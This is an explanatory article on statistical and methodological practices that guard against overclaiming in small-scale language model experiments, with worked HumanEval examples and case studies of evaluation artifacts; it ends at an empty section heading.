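# Research practices for avoiding overclaiming in small-scale language model experiments

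## What overclaiming is and which practices guard against it

Overclaiming is stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence supports. In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, much of the evidence comes from small-scale experiments. An experiment is small-scale if it has small models, few test questions, few repeated runs or a small budget. Any one of these limits is enough, so a test of a very large model on only 50 questions is small-scale. Usually one person or a few people run these experiments.

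A claim can be overstated even if all its numbers are correct. Under a grading rubric in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a claim is overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version of it, for example when a method is said to win "consistently" or "always" but its results vary or include ties or losses.

### From a prompt to a claim

Suppose one person fine-tunes (trains further) a language model with about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a few thousand worked programming exercises, and wants to know whether the model now writes better code. A common test is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem is an item, meaning one test question or prompt.

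The evaluation harness is the code that prompts the model, cuts off and parses its output, and scores it. For each HumanEval item, it assembles a prompt from a header, the first line of a Python function and a short description of the function's task. The model continues this text. It would otherwise go on to write more functions, so Chen and colleagues stopped it at the first new line that began with a word such as "class", "def" or "print". The text before that line is the parsed answer. The harness runs this answer against the problem's unit tests, which are small checks with known correct results, averaging 7.7 per problem. The item passes only if every check passes. An item-level result is the model's output on one item together with its score.

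An aggregate score is one number that summarizes the results over many items. Chen and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For each problem, they draw n attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average the results over the problems. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. They used n = 200, but a person paying for their own computing may draw only one attempt per problem, so each item scores either 0 or 1.

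Suppose the original model passes 25 of the 164 problems (15.2%) and the fine-tuned model passes 33 (20.1%). The researcher writes, "Fine-tuning on worked exercises improves the coding ability of small language models." That claim rests on a difference of eight problems, from one model, one training run and one test.

Many tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, have no unit tests, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The score then also depends on the judge's prompt and its errors, such as a preference for longer answers.

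### Four ways the claim can fail

The gain of eight problems may be an artifact, an apparent effect produced by the measurement or setup rather than by the thing under study. If the harness cuts every output at a fixed length, a model that writes long answers fails problems it could have solved, and training that only shortens its answers appears to improve its code. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports a 15.3-point HumanEval gain for a model of 0.6 billion parameters that became an 8.0-point loss when the length limit was doubled. A badly measured starting score has a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces much of the apparent gain from training one mathematics model to its chat template, the fixed text that a harness wraps around each question. The template had lowered the untrained model's score, and training mostly restored it to its level without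 the template.

Even if the measurement is sound, the gain may be noise. Training and sampling involve random choices fixed by a number called the seed, and with another seed the fine-tuned model might have passed 27 items. The 164 problems are also a sample of those someone could have written. Small tests therefore have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Low power also inflates the effects a study does detect, because in a small sample only an unusually large difference stands out from the noise. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) covers both problems in its review of 257 papers from 1981 to 2024, which it sorts into 22 recurring concerns. When scores are very low, as with models that pass three and five of 164 items, some researchers set a measurement floor, a score below which they do not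 interpret differences between models.

The person may also have tried many prompts, models, settings or analyses and reported those that gave the result they wanted, which is called specification search. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes an imaginary nutrition researcher who asks a language model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords it, changes the output format, adjusts the randomness of the sampling and reruns until one configuration gives a significant result, then reports that one. Rerunning that configuration may well give the same answer, so an ordinary reproduction does not expose the problem.

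There is a lot of room for such a search. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a pull toward a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. By choosing among the combinations, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring "across three models from different families", no anchoring, or the opposite effect. Choosing a setting is not in itself misconduct. Chen and colleagues reported one comparison model's best score from three sampling temperatures (the setting for randomness), but they disclosed the choice, so readers can allow for it.

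A claim can also be too broad even when the number behind it is correct. The imagined claim generalizes from one model to "small language models", from 164 short Python functions to coding, and from passing unit tests to having an ability. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) says researchers often generalize in this way, writing that a model solves a cognitive task when it has scored higher than others on a particular dataset.

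A dispute over mathematics training shows how such a step can mislead. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy on a test called MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and giving rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Under random rewards, models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. One explanation is contamination, which means that the training data included test items. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers point to the training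 algorithm or the strength of the original model, and the question remains open. But a small project that had trained only the Qwen model, rewarded only correct answers, and tested only on MATH-500 would have measured a real 29.1-point rise and probably credited all of it to those rewards.

### The practices

These failures need different remedies. Repeating a run with ten seeds does nothing about a length limit that cuts off answers in all ten.

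| Practice | What the researcher does | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Makes a dated record of hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data | Selection from many attempts |
| Pre-registered limitations | States before the run what the study will be unable to show, whatever the result | Too broad a claim |
| Reading outputs | Reads individual outputs next to their scores | Artifact |
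| Repeated runs and intervals | Runs several seeds and reports a range of plausible values | Noise |
| Negative controls | Runs a condition in which the claimed effect should be absent | Artifact; wrong explanation of a gain |
| Fresh test data | Tests on items that played no part in training or in the choice of settings | Selection; too broad a claim |
| Second model family | Repeats the experiment on a model from another developer | Too broad a claim |
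| Narrower wording | Names the model, the test and the measure in the claim | Too broad a claim |

In the mathematics dispute, the random rewards were a negative control, Llama and OLMo2 were additional model families, and AIME 2025 was fresh test data.

A preregistration is most useful when it contains a decision rule that specifies in advance what the researcher will conclude from each possible result. In the coding example, the rule might be to report an improvement on HumanEval if the fine-tuned model passes at least 12 more items than the original, averaged over five seeds, and to report no detectable gain otherwise. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for recording the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the treatment of refusals and malformed outputs, and the number of prompt variants the researcher tried beforehand. A preregistration can also state a limitation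 in a single sentence, such as "We test one model family, so we can't draw conclusions about others."

Narrowing a claim's wording requires no further runs. The coding claim could read, "In one training run, fine-tuning raised this model's HumanEval score from 15.2% to 20.1%." *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) similarly recommends replacing "state-of-the-art" with "ranks first on this benchmark". Because readers may take the two phrases to mean the same thing, it also recommends reporting win rates and effect sizes beside the new one. The narrower coding claim is still wrong if the 20.1% comes from cut-off answers.

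### Why an honest researcher can still overclaim

Confirmatory analysis tests a claim that the researcher fixed in advance, while exploratory analysis searches data for claims to test later. Science needs both, and *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) stresses that preregistration distinguishes them without favoring either. Presenting exploration as confirmation is an error because the same data are used both to suggest the claim and to test it.

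The usual tests of statistical significance are unreliable when the number of tests is unknown. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and by convention researchers call a result with a p-value below 0.05 significant. Across twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%.

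A researcher who runs a single test can have the same problem, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014). Suppose the fine-tuned coding model shows no overall gain, but the researcher notices that it does much better on problems about text strings. This makes sense because the training exercises contained many of those, so the researcher tests that one difference and finds it significant. If the gain had appeared on list problems or short problems instead, that would also have made sense, and the researcher would have tested it. Gelman and Loken write this procedure as T(y; φ(y)), where the analysis choices φ depend on the data y even though only one test T is run. The effect on the p-value is the same as if the researcher had deliberately fished for a result. Gelman and Loken call this a garden of forking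 paths, and they do not accuse researchers who do it of cheating.

Faulty memory makes overclaiming worse. Nosek and colleagues describe hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, and note that researchers can sincerely misremember what a study was for. Vague predictions make such mistakes easier because they fit many results. For example, "Fine-tuning will improve coding" fits a gain on any one of five coding tests.

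Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of gray as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a large new sample and chose their analysis in advance. If the original estimate was right, the repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59, according to American Scientist.

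### Preregistration before language models

Medicine was the first field to require advance registration. The US National Library of Medicine opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if they were registered. Compliance is still patchy. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) found that among 72 authors who had registered late and had answered the journal's question about registration, 60 wrongly stated that they had registered in advance.

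CONSORT is a standard for reporting medical trials, first published in 1996, though writers on machine learning sometimes cite it as medicine's registry. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a checklist of 30 items for the finished article. One item covers the name of the registry, the trial's number and the date of registration, which all come from a separate registry. An author can complete the checklist after seeing every result, but registration has to come before the results.

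*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares large US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered, and 2 showed such a benefit. Other things also changed over those decades, though Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of them as explanations, such as a shift away from placebo comparisons. Registration is a more plausible explanation because 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which an unregistered trial could have presented as its main result.

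Psychology later adopted preregistration as one of its main reforms after the replication crisis. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated published experiments. Vaccaro recounts that 97% of the originals had reported significant results, while 36% of the repeats did, and that the effects in the repeats were about half the original size.

Natural language processing, the field that studies language models, was late to take up preregistration. When van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive of papers, they found four that mentioned preregistration, two of which had preregistered their own work. They proposed questions for researchers to answer before a study, covering the hypotheses, the parameter settings, the split of the data into training and test sets, and the analysis. They also suggested that researchers write down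 which errors they expect before reading a system's outputs. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, described machine learning's version of inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results, in which researchers try various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising.

Preregistration does not transfer perfectly from medicine to language model research. A trial registered before its first patient enrolls has no data for researchers to look at in advance, and recruiting more patients to try another analysis is slow and expensive. With a language model that is already public, researchers can run the whole test in an afternoon, for a few dollars, before registering the study. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register the full procedure and then run the deciding test on the first suitable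 model released after the registration date.

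## How much a small test set and a few runs can show

Suppose one model passes 49 of the 164 HumanEval problems (30%) and another passes 59 (36%). What this 6-point gap means depends on how much the scores would have changed if the researcher had used different problems, sampled new answers or retrained the models.

### The error in one score

Statisticians usually treat the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this approach for language models, and several later papers build on it. The score is then an estimate of the model's accuracy on the larger set. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

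SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For 30% on 164 items, this gives √(0.30 × 0.70/164) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from 23% to 37%. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

The assumption that test questions are a sample from a larger set doesn't suit every claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the exception of a driving test whose questions are all public, where only those questions matter. But a claim that one model writes better code than another is about problems outside the test.

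The second model's standard error is 3.7 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(3.6² + 3.7²) = 5.2 points. The gap would then be 6 points plus or minus 10, a range that runs from the second model being 4 points worse to it being 16 points better.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The two scores are correlated because both models attempted the same problems, and problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this correlation by subtracting the scores problem by problem. Problems that both models solve or both fail then have a difference of zero.

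Suppose the models disagree on 32 of the 164 items, or about 20%. The second model alone passes 21 of these, and the first alone passes 11. If d is the share of items on which they disagree and δ is the gap, the standard error is

SE = √((d − δ²)/n) = √((0.20 − 0.06²)/164) = 0.035

The interval shrinks to about plus or minus 7 points, from −1 to +13, which still includes zero. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for this kind of data, leads to the same conclusion. It uses only the items on which the models disagree, and its statistic here is (21 − 11)²/32 = 3.1, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

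Pairing requires no extra runs, only the item-level results of both models. When these are missing, researchers can roughly estimate the paired standard error of a gap from the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Wang found that the two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models, and in the example they are 3.5 and 3.6 points respectively. For models that pass about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates that a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 points in a paired one.

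### How many items a study needs

A study cannot reliably detect a true gap equal to its significance threshold, because the measured gap will fall below the threshold half the time.

For 80% power, the usual target, the true gap has to lie further out. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting δ = 2.80 × √((d − δ²)/n) and solving for n gives

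n = 2.80² × (d − δ²)/δ² = 7.85 × 0.1964/0.0036 ≈ 430

So the comparison needs about 430 items. With 164, its power is about 40%. An unpaired comparison would need about 960 items for each model. The same formula gives the requirement for other gaps and rates of disagreement:

| True gap | Models disagree on 10% of items | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 4 points | 480 | 970 | 1,460 |
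| 6 points | 210 | 430 | 650 |
| 8 points | 110 | 240 | 360 |

A researcher can estimate the rate of disagreement before the run by using validation data, which is kept separate from the final test. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) checked this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They found that agreement between models on the validation items correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with agreement on the test items.

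"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) brought power analysis to the attention of language researchers, who had largely ignored it. The paper examined GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests. On its smallest test, WNLI, which has 147 items, a new model needed to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for a comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed an improvement reported an average gain of 1.7 points on WNLI.

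Miller calculates in a planning example that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. But the example contains an error. For two sets of scores that each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is 1/12, not 1/9 as Miller has it. Correcting this reduces the requirement to about 730 items. Accounting for the randomness of sampled answers, which the example leaves out, would raise it.

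#### Several answers per item

A researcher who can't get more test items can reduce the variance of a score by sampling more answers to each item. Part of the variance comes from differences between items, and the rest comes from the randomness of each answer. Averaging K answers per item divides only the second part by K. If the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, Miller calculates that two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. In that case, no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

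Averaging often helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between items. Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together lower the significance threshold on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points.

Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model nearly always give the same answer, as an alternative to sampling more answers per question. For example, if the model's chance of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, zero temperature turns every chance above one half into 1 and every other chance into 0. The variance between questions then rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single random answer at the original temperature, but sampling more answers per question can no longer reduce it. In other cases, changing the temperature also shifts the average score.

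#### Related items

All these formulas assume that the items are drawn independently. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by including many variants of one problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a test that fills templates of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% intervals were no wider than with 100, and they contained the true score only about half the time.

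If m items come from each source and results within a source have correlation ρ, then n items carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for problems from the same template, so 100 problems from 10 templates carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. Results on tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, were much less correlated, with a ρ of about 0.04.

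Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests, which estimate the correlation from the test results. Qiu found that a similar method, resampling whole repositories, is unreliable when there are few sources. Its intervals covered the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results on other questions or by other systems, which raised coverage for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98%.

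### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far describe two particular models. But a researcher who fine-tunes a model usually wants to make a claim about the training method, and the same method with another seed produces a different model.

More items cannot remove this variation. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, R is the number of runs per arm (each version of the experiment) and V is the variance of the per-item difference, the variance of the gap is roughly

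V/n + 2σ²/R

Adding test items shrinks only the first term. With one run per arm and a σ of 2 points, the second term alone makes the gap uncertain by ±5.5 points, however many items the test has.

When a model samples its answers, each answer is a separate draw, so lucky and unlucky answers cancel out over many items. A training seed is drawn once and changes the parameters behind every answer. Wang notes that averaging over items therefore does not cancel out the seed's effect.

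*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports an extreme case of variation between seeds in models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The test included logic problems whose answers were "true", "false" or "unknown". Changing only the seed cut one model's accuracy on the "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model then answered "unknown" to most of them. More "true" problems would have measured this drop more precisely, but they would not have shown whether the training method or the seed caused it.

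Even a correct significance test can mislead. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and, on one test of factual questions, found significant differences more often than chance would produce. The models in those pairs probably did differ, but because of the seed rather than the training method.

#### What three seeds can show

Suppose the researcher trains three models per arm and finds a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(2/3) = 1.6 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the t distribution, rather than 1.96, because a standard deviation estimated from six runs is itself uncertain. The interval is about plus or minus 4.5 points. Five runs per arm would reduce it to 2.9 points, and ten to 1.9.

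This interval covers only the variation between runs on the same 164 items. A claim that the method helps on other problems also has to account for the error from the choice of items, which brings the combined uncertainty to roughly plus or minus 8 points.

Two points is a plausible value for σ, but it varies a lot:

- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations over three training seeds of a four-billion-parameter model. Most were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9 on a coding test.
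- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports values of about 0.3 to 0.8 points for a baseline on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and adds that three runs are too few to establish significance.
- *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text. It concludes that differences of about one point between single runs can't be interpreted.

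These values are rough because three runs are too few to estimate the spread between runs precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 2 points from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

The scores may not follow a normal distribution either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which looks more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. If each run has a one in three chance of failing this way, a set of three runs will include no failures about 30% of the time.

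The researchers spent several weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy and built five new training sets to improve the score. They later found that the spread between seeds was 7.7 points, larger than every effect they had been interpreting. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, compared with a standard error of about 1.7 points from their 1,000 test items (usually quoted as plus or minus 3.4 points). To detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per arm. An effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40, and they did not have the resources for either.

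#### Repeating one prompt

Researchers face a similar shortage when they train nothing and instead ask one model the same question several times under two conditions. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated this for studies that count the brands a chatbot recommends. The simulated effect was large by convention. If there were no ties, an answer from one condition would contain more brands than an answer from the other about 74% of the time. With five answers per condition, a common number in such studies, the chance of detecting the effect (the power) was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.43 and 0.63 with ten answers, and reached 0.80 with 15 to 25.

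These figures are for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and so suits counts that aren't normally distributed. A t-test needed a similar number of answers. With three results per condition, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test cannot reach the 5% level. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every result in one condition is higher than every result in the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The same limit applies to three training seeds per condition.

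Żatuchin's simulation covers only brand counts from one model and one prompt. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in such studies, and withdrew several results from the paper's first version because the analysis code had replaced the real data with synthetic data. The power figures are new in the corrected version and agree with the general arithmetic of small samples, so there is little reason to doubt that five repeats are too few. When Żatuchin pooled eight prompts and three models into one test, five answers from each model to each prompt were enough to detect the same effect almost every time, but that design only supports a claim about the average over prompts and models.

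### When the usual interval fails

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. With few items, the approximation can be poor. If a model passes all 20 items on a test, its estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes only one of the 20, the interval extends below 0%.

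Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. They recommend using one of two replacements.

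The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error at that accuracy rather than at the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s passes in n items, the updated distribution is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and the interval is its middle 95%. Either interval takes a line or two of code to compute.

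| Items passed | Usual interval | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 1 of 20 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| 49 of 164 | 23% to 37% | 23% to 37% | 23% to 37% |

The choice makes almost no difference in the running example, but it matters for tests with a few dozen items and for scores near 0% or 100%. This is one reason some projects set measurement floors.

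The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's. For comparing two models tested on the same few items, they recommend a paired Bayesian interval and provide code for it.

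### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power inflates significant results. In the running example, with 164 items and 20% disagreement, a measured gap has to exceed about 6.8 points to be significant. If the true gap is 6 points, every significant result therefore exaggerates it, and the average significant gap is about 9 points.

The distortion grows as the true effect shrinks. If the true gap is 2 points, the study has about a 9% chance of a significant result. Significant gaps average about 8 points, four times the true value, and about one in 16 puts the worse model ahead. Card and colleagues give a milder example with 500 items, a true gain of 2 points, and models that disagree on 10% of items. Power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain 1.9 times on average. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to 1.1 times.

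This can spoil the follow-up study too. A researcher who measures a significant 9-point gap and plans a repeat to detect a gap that size would calculate that about 190 items are enough. If the true gap is 6 points, the repeat has only about a 45% chance of reaching significance. It is safer to plan around the smallest gap that would matter.

### Several tests at once

A small project may be planned around one comparison but end up running many, because adding a benchmark takes little effort. If a fine-tuned model is no better than the original, the chance of at least one false positive over 11 independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Tests that compare the same two models on different benchmarks are rarely independent. This usually lowers the chance below 43%, but false positives then tend to come in groups, since one lucky training run can raise several scores together. Dhar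 and colleagues list uncorrected multiple comparisons among the recurring problems in their review.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient thresholds, stopping at the first failure. Suppose three benchmarks give p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041:

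1. The smallest, 0.012, is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so this result is significant.
2. The next, 0.030, is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so it is not significant and the procedure stops.
3. The last, 0.041, is therefore not significant either, although it is below 0.05.

Without the correction, the researcher would have reported gains on all three benchmarks.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. With 11 tests, the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.0045, and detecting the 6-point gap at that level takes about 740 items instead of 430. Naming one main test in advance avoids most of this difficulty. Holm's method works only if the researcher counts every test, including those left out of the paper.

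### When a result is not significant

A paired interval from −1 to +13 points is consistent with no difference between the two models, but also with a gain of 12 points. Reporting either "no effect" or a reliable improvement would therefore be an overclaim.

Identical scores don't show that two models are equally good either. Suppose both models pass the same 49 items, and each passes another 16 that the other fails. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

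To support a claim of no meaningful difference, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and show that the true gap lies inside it. The standard method is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), one to reject a gap below −2 points and the other to reject a gap above +2. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. In the case of identical scores, the 90% interval is about ±5.7 points. That would support equivalence within 6 points, if the researcher had chosen that margin beforehand, but not within 2.

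Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many items such tests need when the models are a compressed model and its original, as part of a study that also audited published claims of equivalence. For a margin m and a true difference of zero, 80% power requires

n = (1.64 + 1.28)² × d/m²

Singh's tables use 0.84 where they should use 1.28. The smaller value is right for a single one-sided test, but equivalence requires both tests to succeed, so Singh's item counts give about 60% power rather than 80%. At the median disagreement in Singh's data, 12% of items, establishing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,570 items rather than the 1,855 in the tables. At the 20% disagreement of the coding example, it takes about 4,300. With 164 items, a researcher could expect to establish equivalence only within about 10 points.

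A null result from only a few training runs is limited in the same way. A small project can still report it accurately by giving the interval, for example: "Over three seeds per arm, the average difference between the two training methods was 0 points (95% interval −4.5 to +4.5), so we can't rule out a gain or a loss of 4 points."

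## False results found by reading individual outputs and rechecking the scoring

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a harness cuts off long answers, it does so in every run, so repeating the experiment gives the same wrong result with a narrower interval. Researchers find such faults by reading the model's inputs and outputs and checking how the code scored the outputs.

### A coding gain that depended on the length limit

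The earlier example of a HumanEval gain that became a loss under a higher length limit comes from Hari Sadasivan's *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (April 2026). The paper describes an attempt to train small models to check their own work and admit uncertainty. Sadasivan fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,085 examples written by larger models. A draft paper reported the HumanEval gain and a 33.9-point rise in the model's score for handling uncertainty, which an LLM judge assigned over 500 test cases. Sadasivan delayed the draft for a second check, and neither gain held up.

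The harness had stopped every HumanEval answer after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). These are the scores at that limit and at twice the length:

| Length limit | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 24 of 164 (14.6%) | 49 of 164 (29.9%) | +15.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 59 of 164 (36.0%) | 46 of 164 (28.0%) | −8.0 points |

A significance test would not have exposed the false gain. Even if the two models had solved no problems in common at 512 tokens, they would have disagreed on 73, and McNemar's statistic would have been (49 − 24)²/73 = 8.6, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

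According to Sadasivan, the fine-tuned model wrote long passages of reasoning before its code, and looked better only because the limit cut the original model's answers less severely. But with the higher limit, the original model solved 35 more problems and the fine-tuned model solved three fewer, which suggests that the original model was the one losing code to the limit. The paper doesn't report how many of each model's answers reached the limit, which would show which explanation is right. It also describes the fine-tuning as changing only the attention layers, but its results table lists a version that changed all the modules, so the two tests may not have used the same model.

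The 8-point loss is uncertain. It comes from one training run, and it would be significant in a paired test only if the models' results differed on at most 43 of the 164 problems. On its own, it supports "we found no gain" better than "the training harms coding". Real harm is plausible, though, because a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding test after similar training. Sadasivan looked at the training data for an explanation and found that 89% of the responses were essays in English rather than code.

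The gain on the judged measure arose because the judge's prompts differed between the models and the judge took the fine-tuned model's cautious phrases as evidence that it could detect possible errors. With identical prompts and sampling settings, the fine-tuned model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39. The fine-tuned model had learned to write phrases like "let me reconsider" but not to correct itself. In another test, Sadasivan told each model that its first answer was wrong, and the fine-tuned model then reached a right answer 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original.

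### A probe that failed on fresh prompts

Sadasivan later tried to detect wrong answers without fine-tuning, using a probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations). The probe was meant to predict whether Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, had answered a question about French cooking correctly.

Such a probe is usually measured by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Sadasivan first used cross-validation on 100 answers, repeatedly fitting the probe to 80 of them and testing it on the other 20, and got an AUC of 0.683. On 193 new prompts written by another language model, the AUC was 0.516.

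Cross-validation tests a probe on answers it has not seen, but those answers come from the same batch as the ones it was trained on. If the correct answers in that batch happen to share a topic or a typical length, the probe can use that similarity to identify them in every round. Sadasivan read five correct and five wrong answers and could not tell them apart by style.

A standard approximation gives these AUCs 95% intervals of about 0.58 to 0.79 for the original answers and 0.43 to 0.61 for the fresh ones, so a weak signal could remain. The fresh questions were also harder, which may explain part of the drop in AUC. Gemma answered 58% of the original questions correctly but only 28% of the fresh ones, although the paper describes both sets as coming from the same distribution. Whatever the cause of the drop, the probe's success does not carry over to questions outside the original hundred.

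Sadasivan now uses a five-step check before believing a result of this kind:

1. Cross-validate on the original data, but don't count a pass as evidence.
2. Test on fresh prompts from an independent source.
3. Fit the probe to every behavior under study, not only the one expected to work. Here, none of the four behaviors passed.
4. Average the activations over several layers, in case the signal lies outside the last one. This raised the AUC to 0.557, still below the required 0.63.
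5. Repeat the test on a model from another family. SmolLM2, from the company Hugging Face, gave an AUC of 0.519.

Sadasivan requires a result to pass all five steps, so each step makes a false positive less likely. If one success among the third and fourth steps were enough, those steps would amount to a specification search. The whole probe experiment takes about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card, so almost any project can run the check.

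### A model that nearly always chose the same letter

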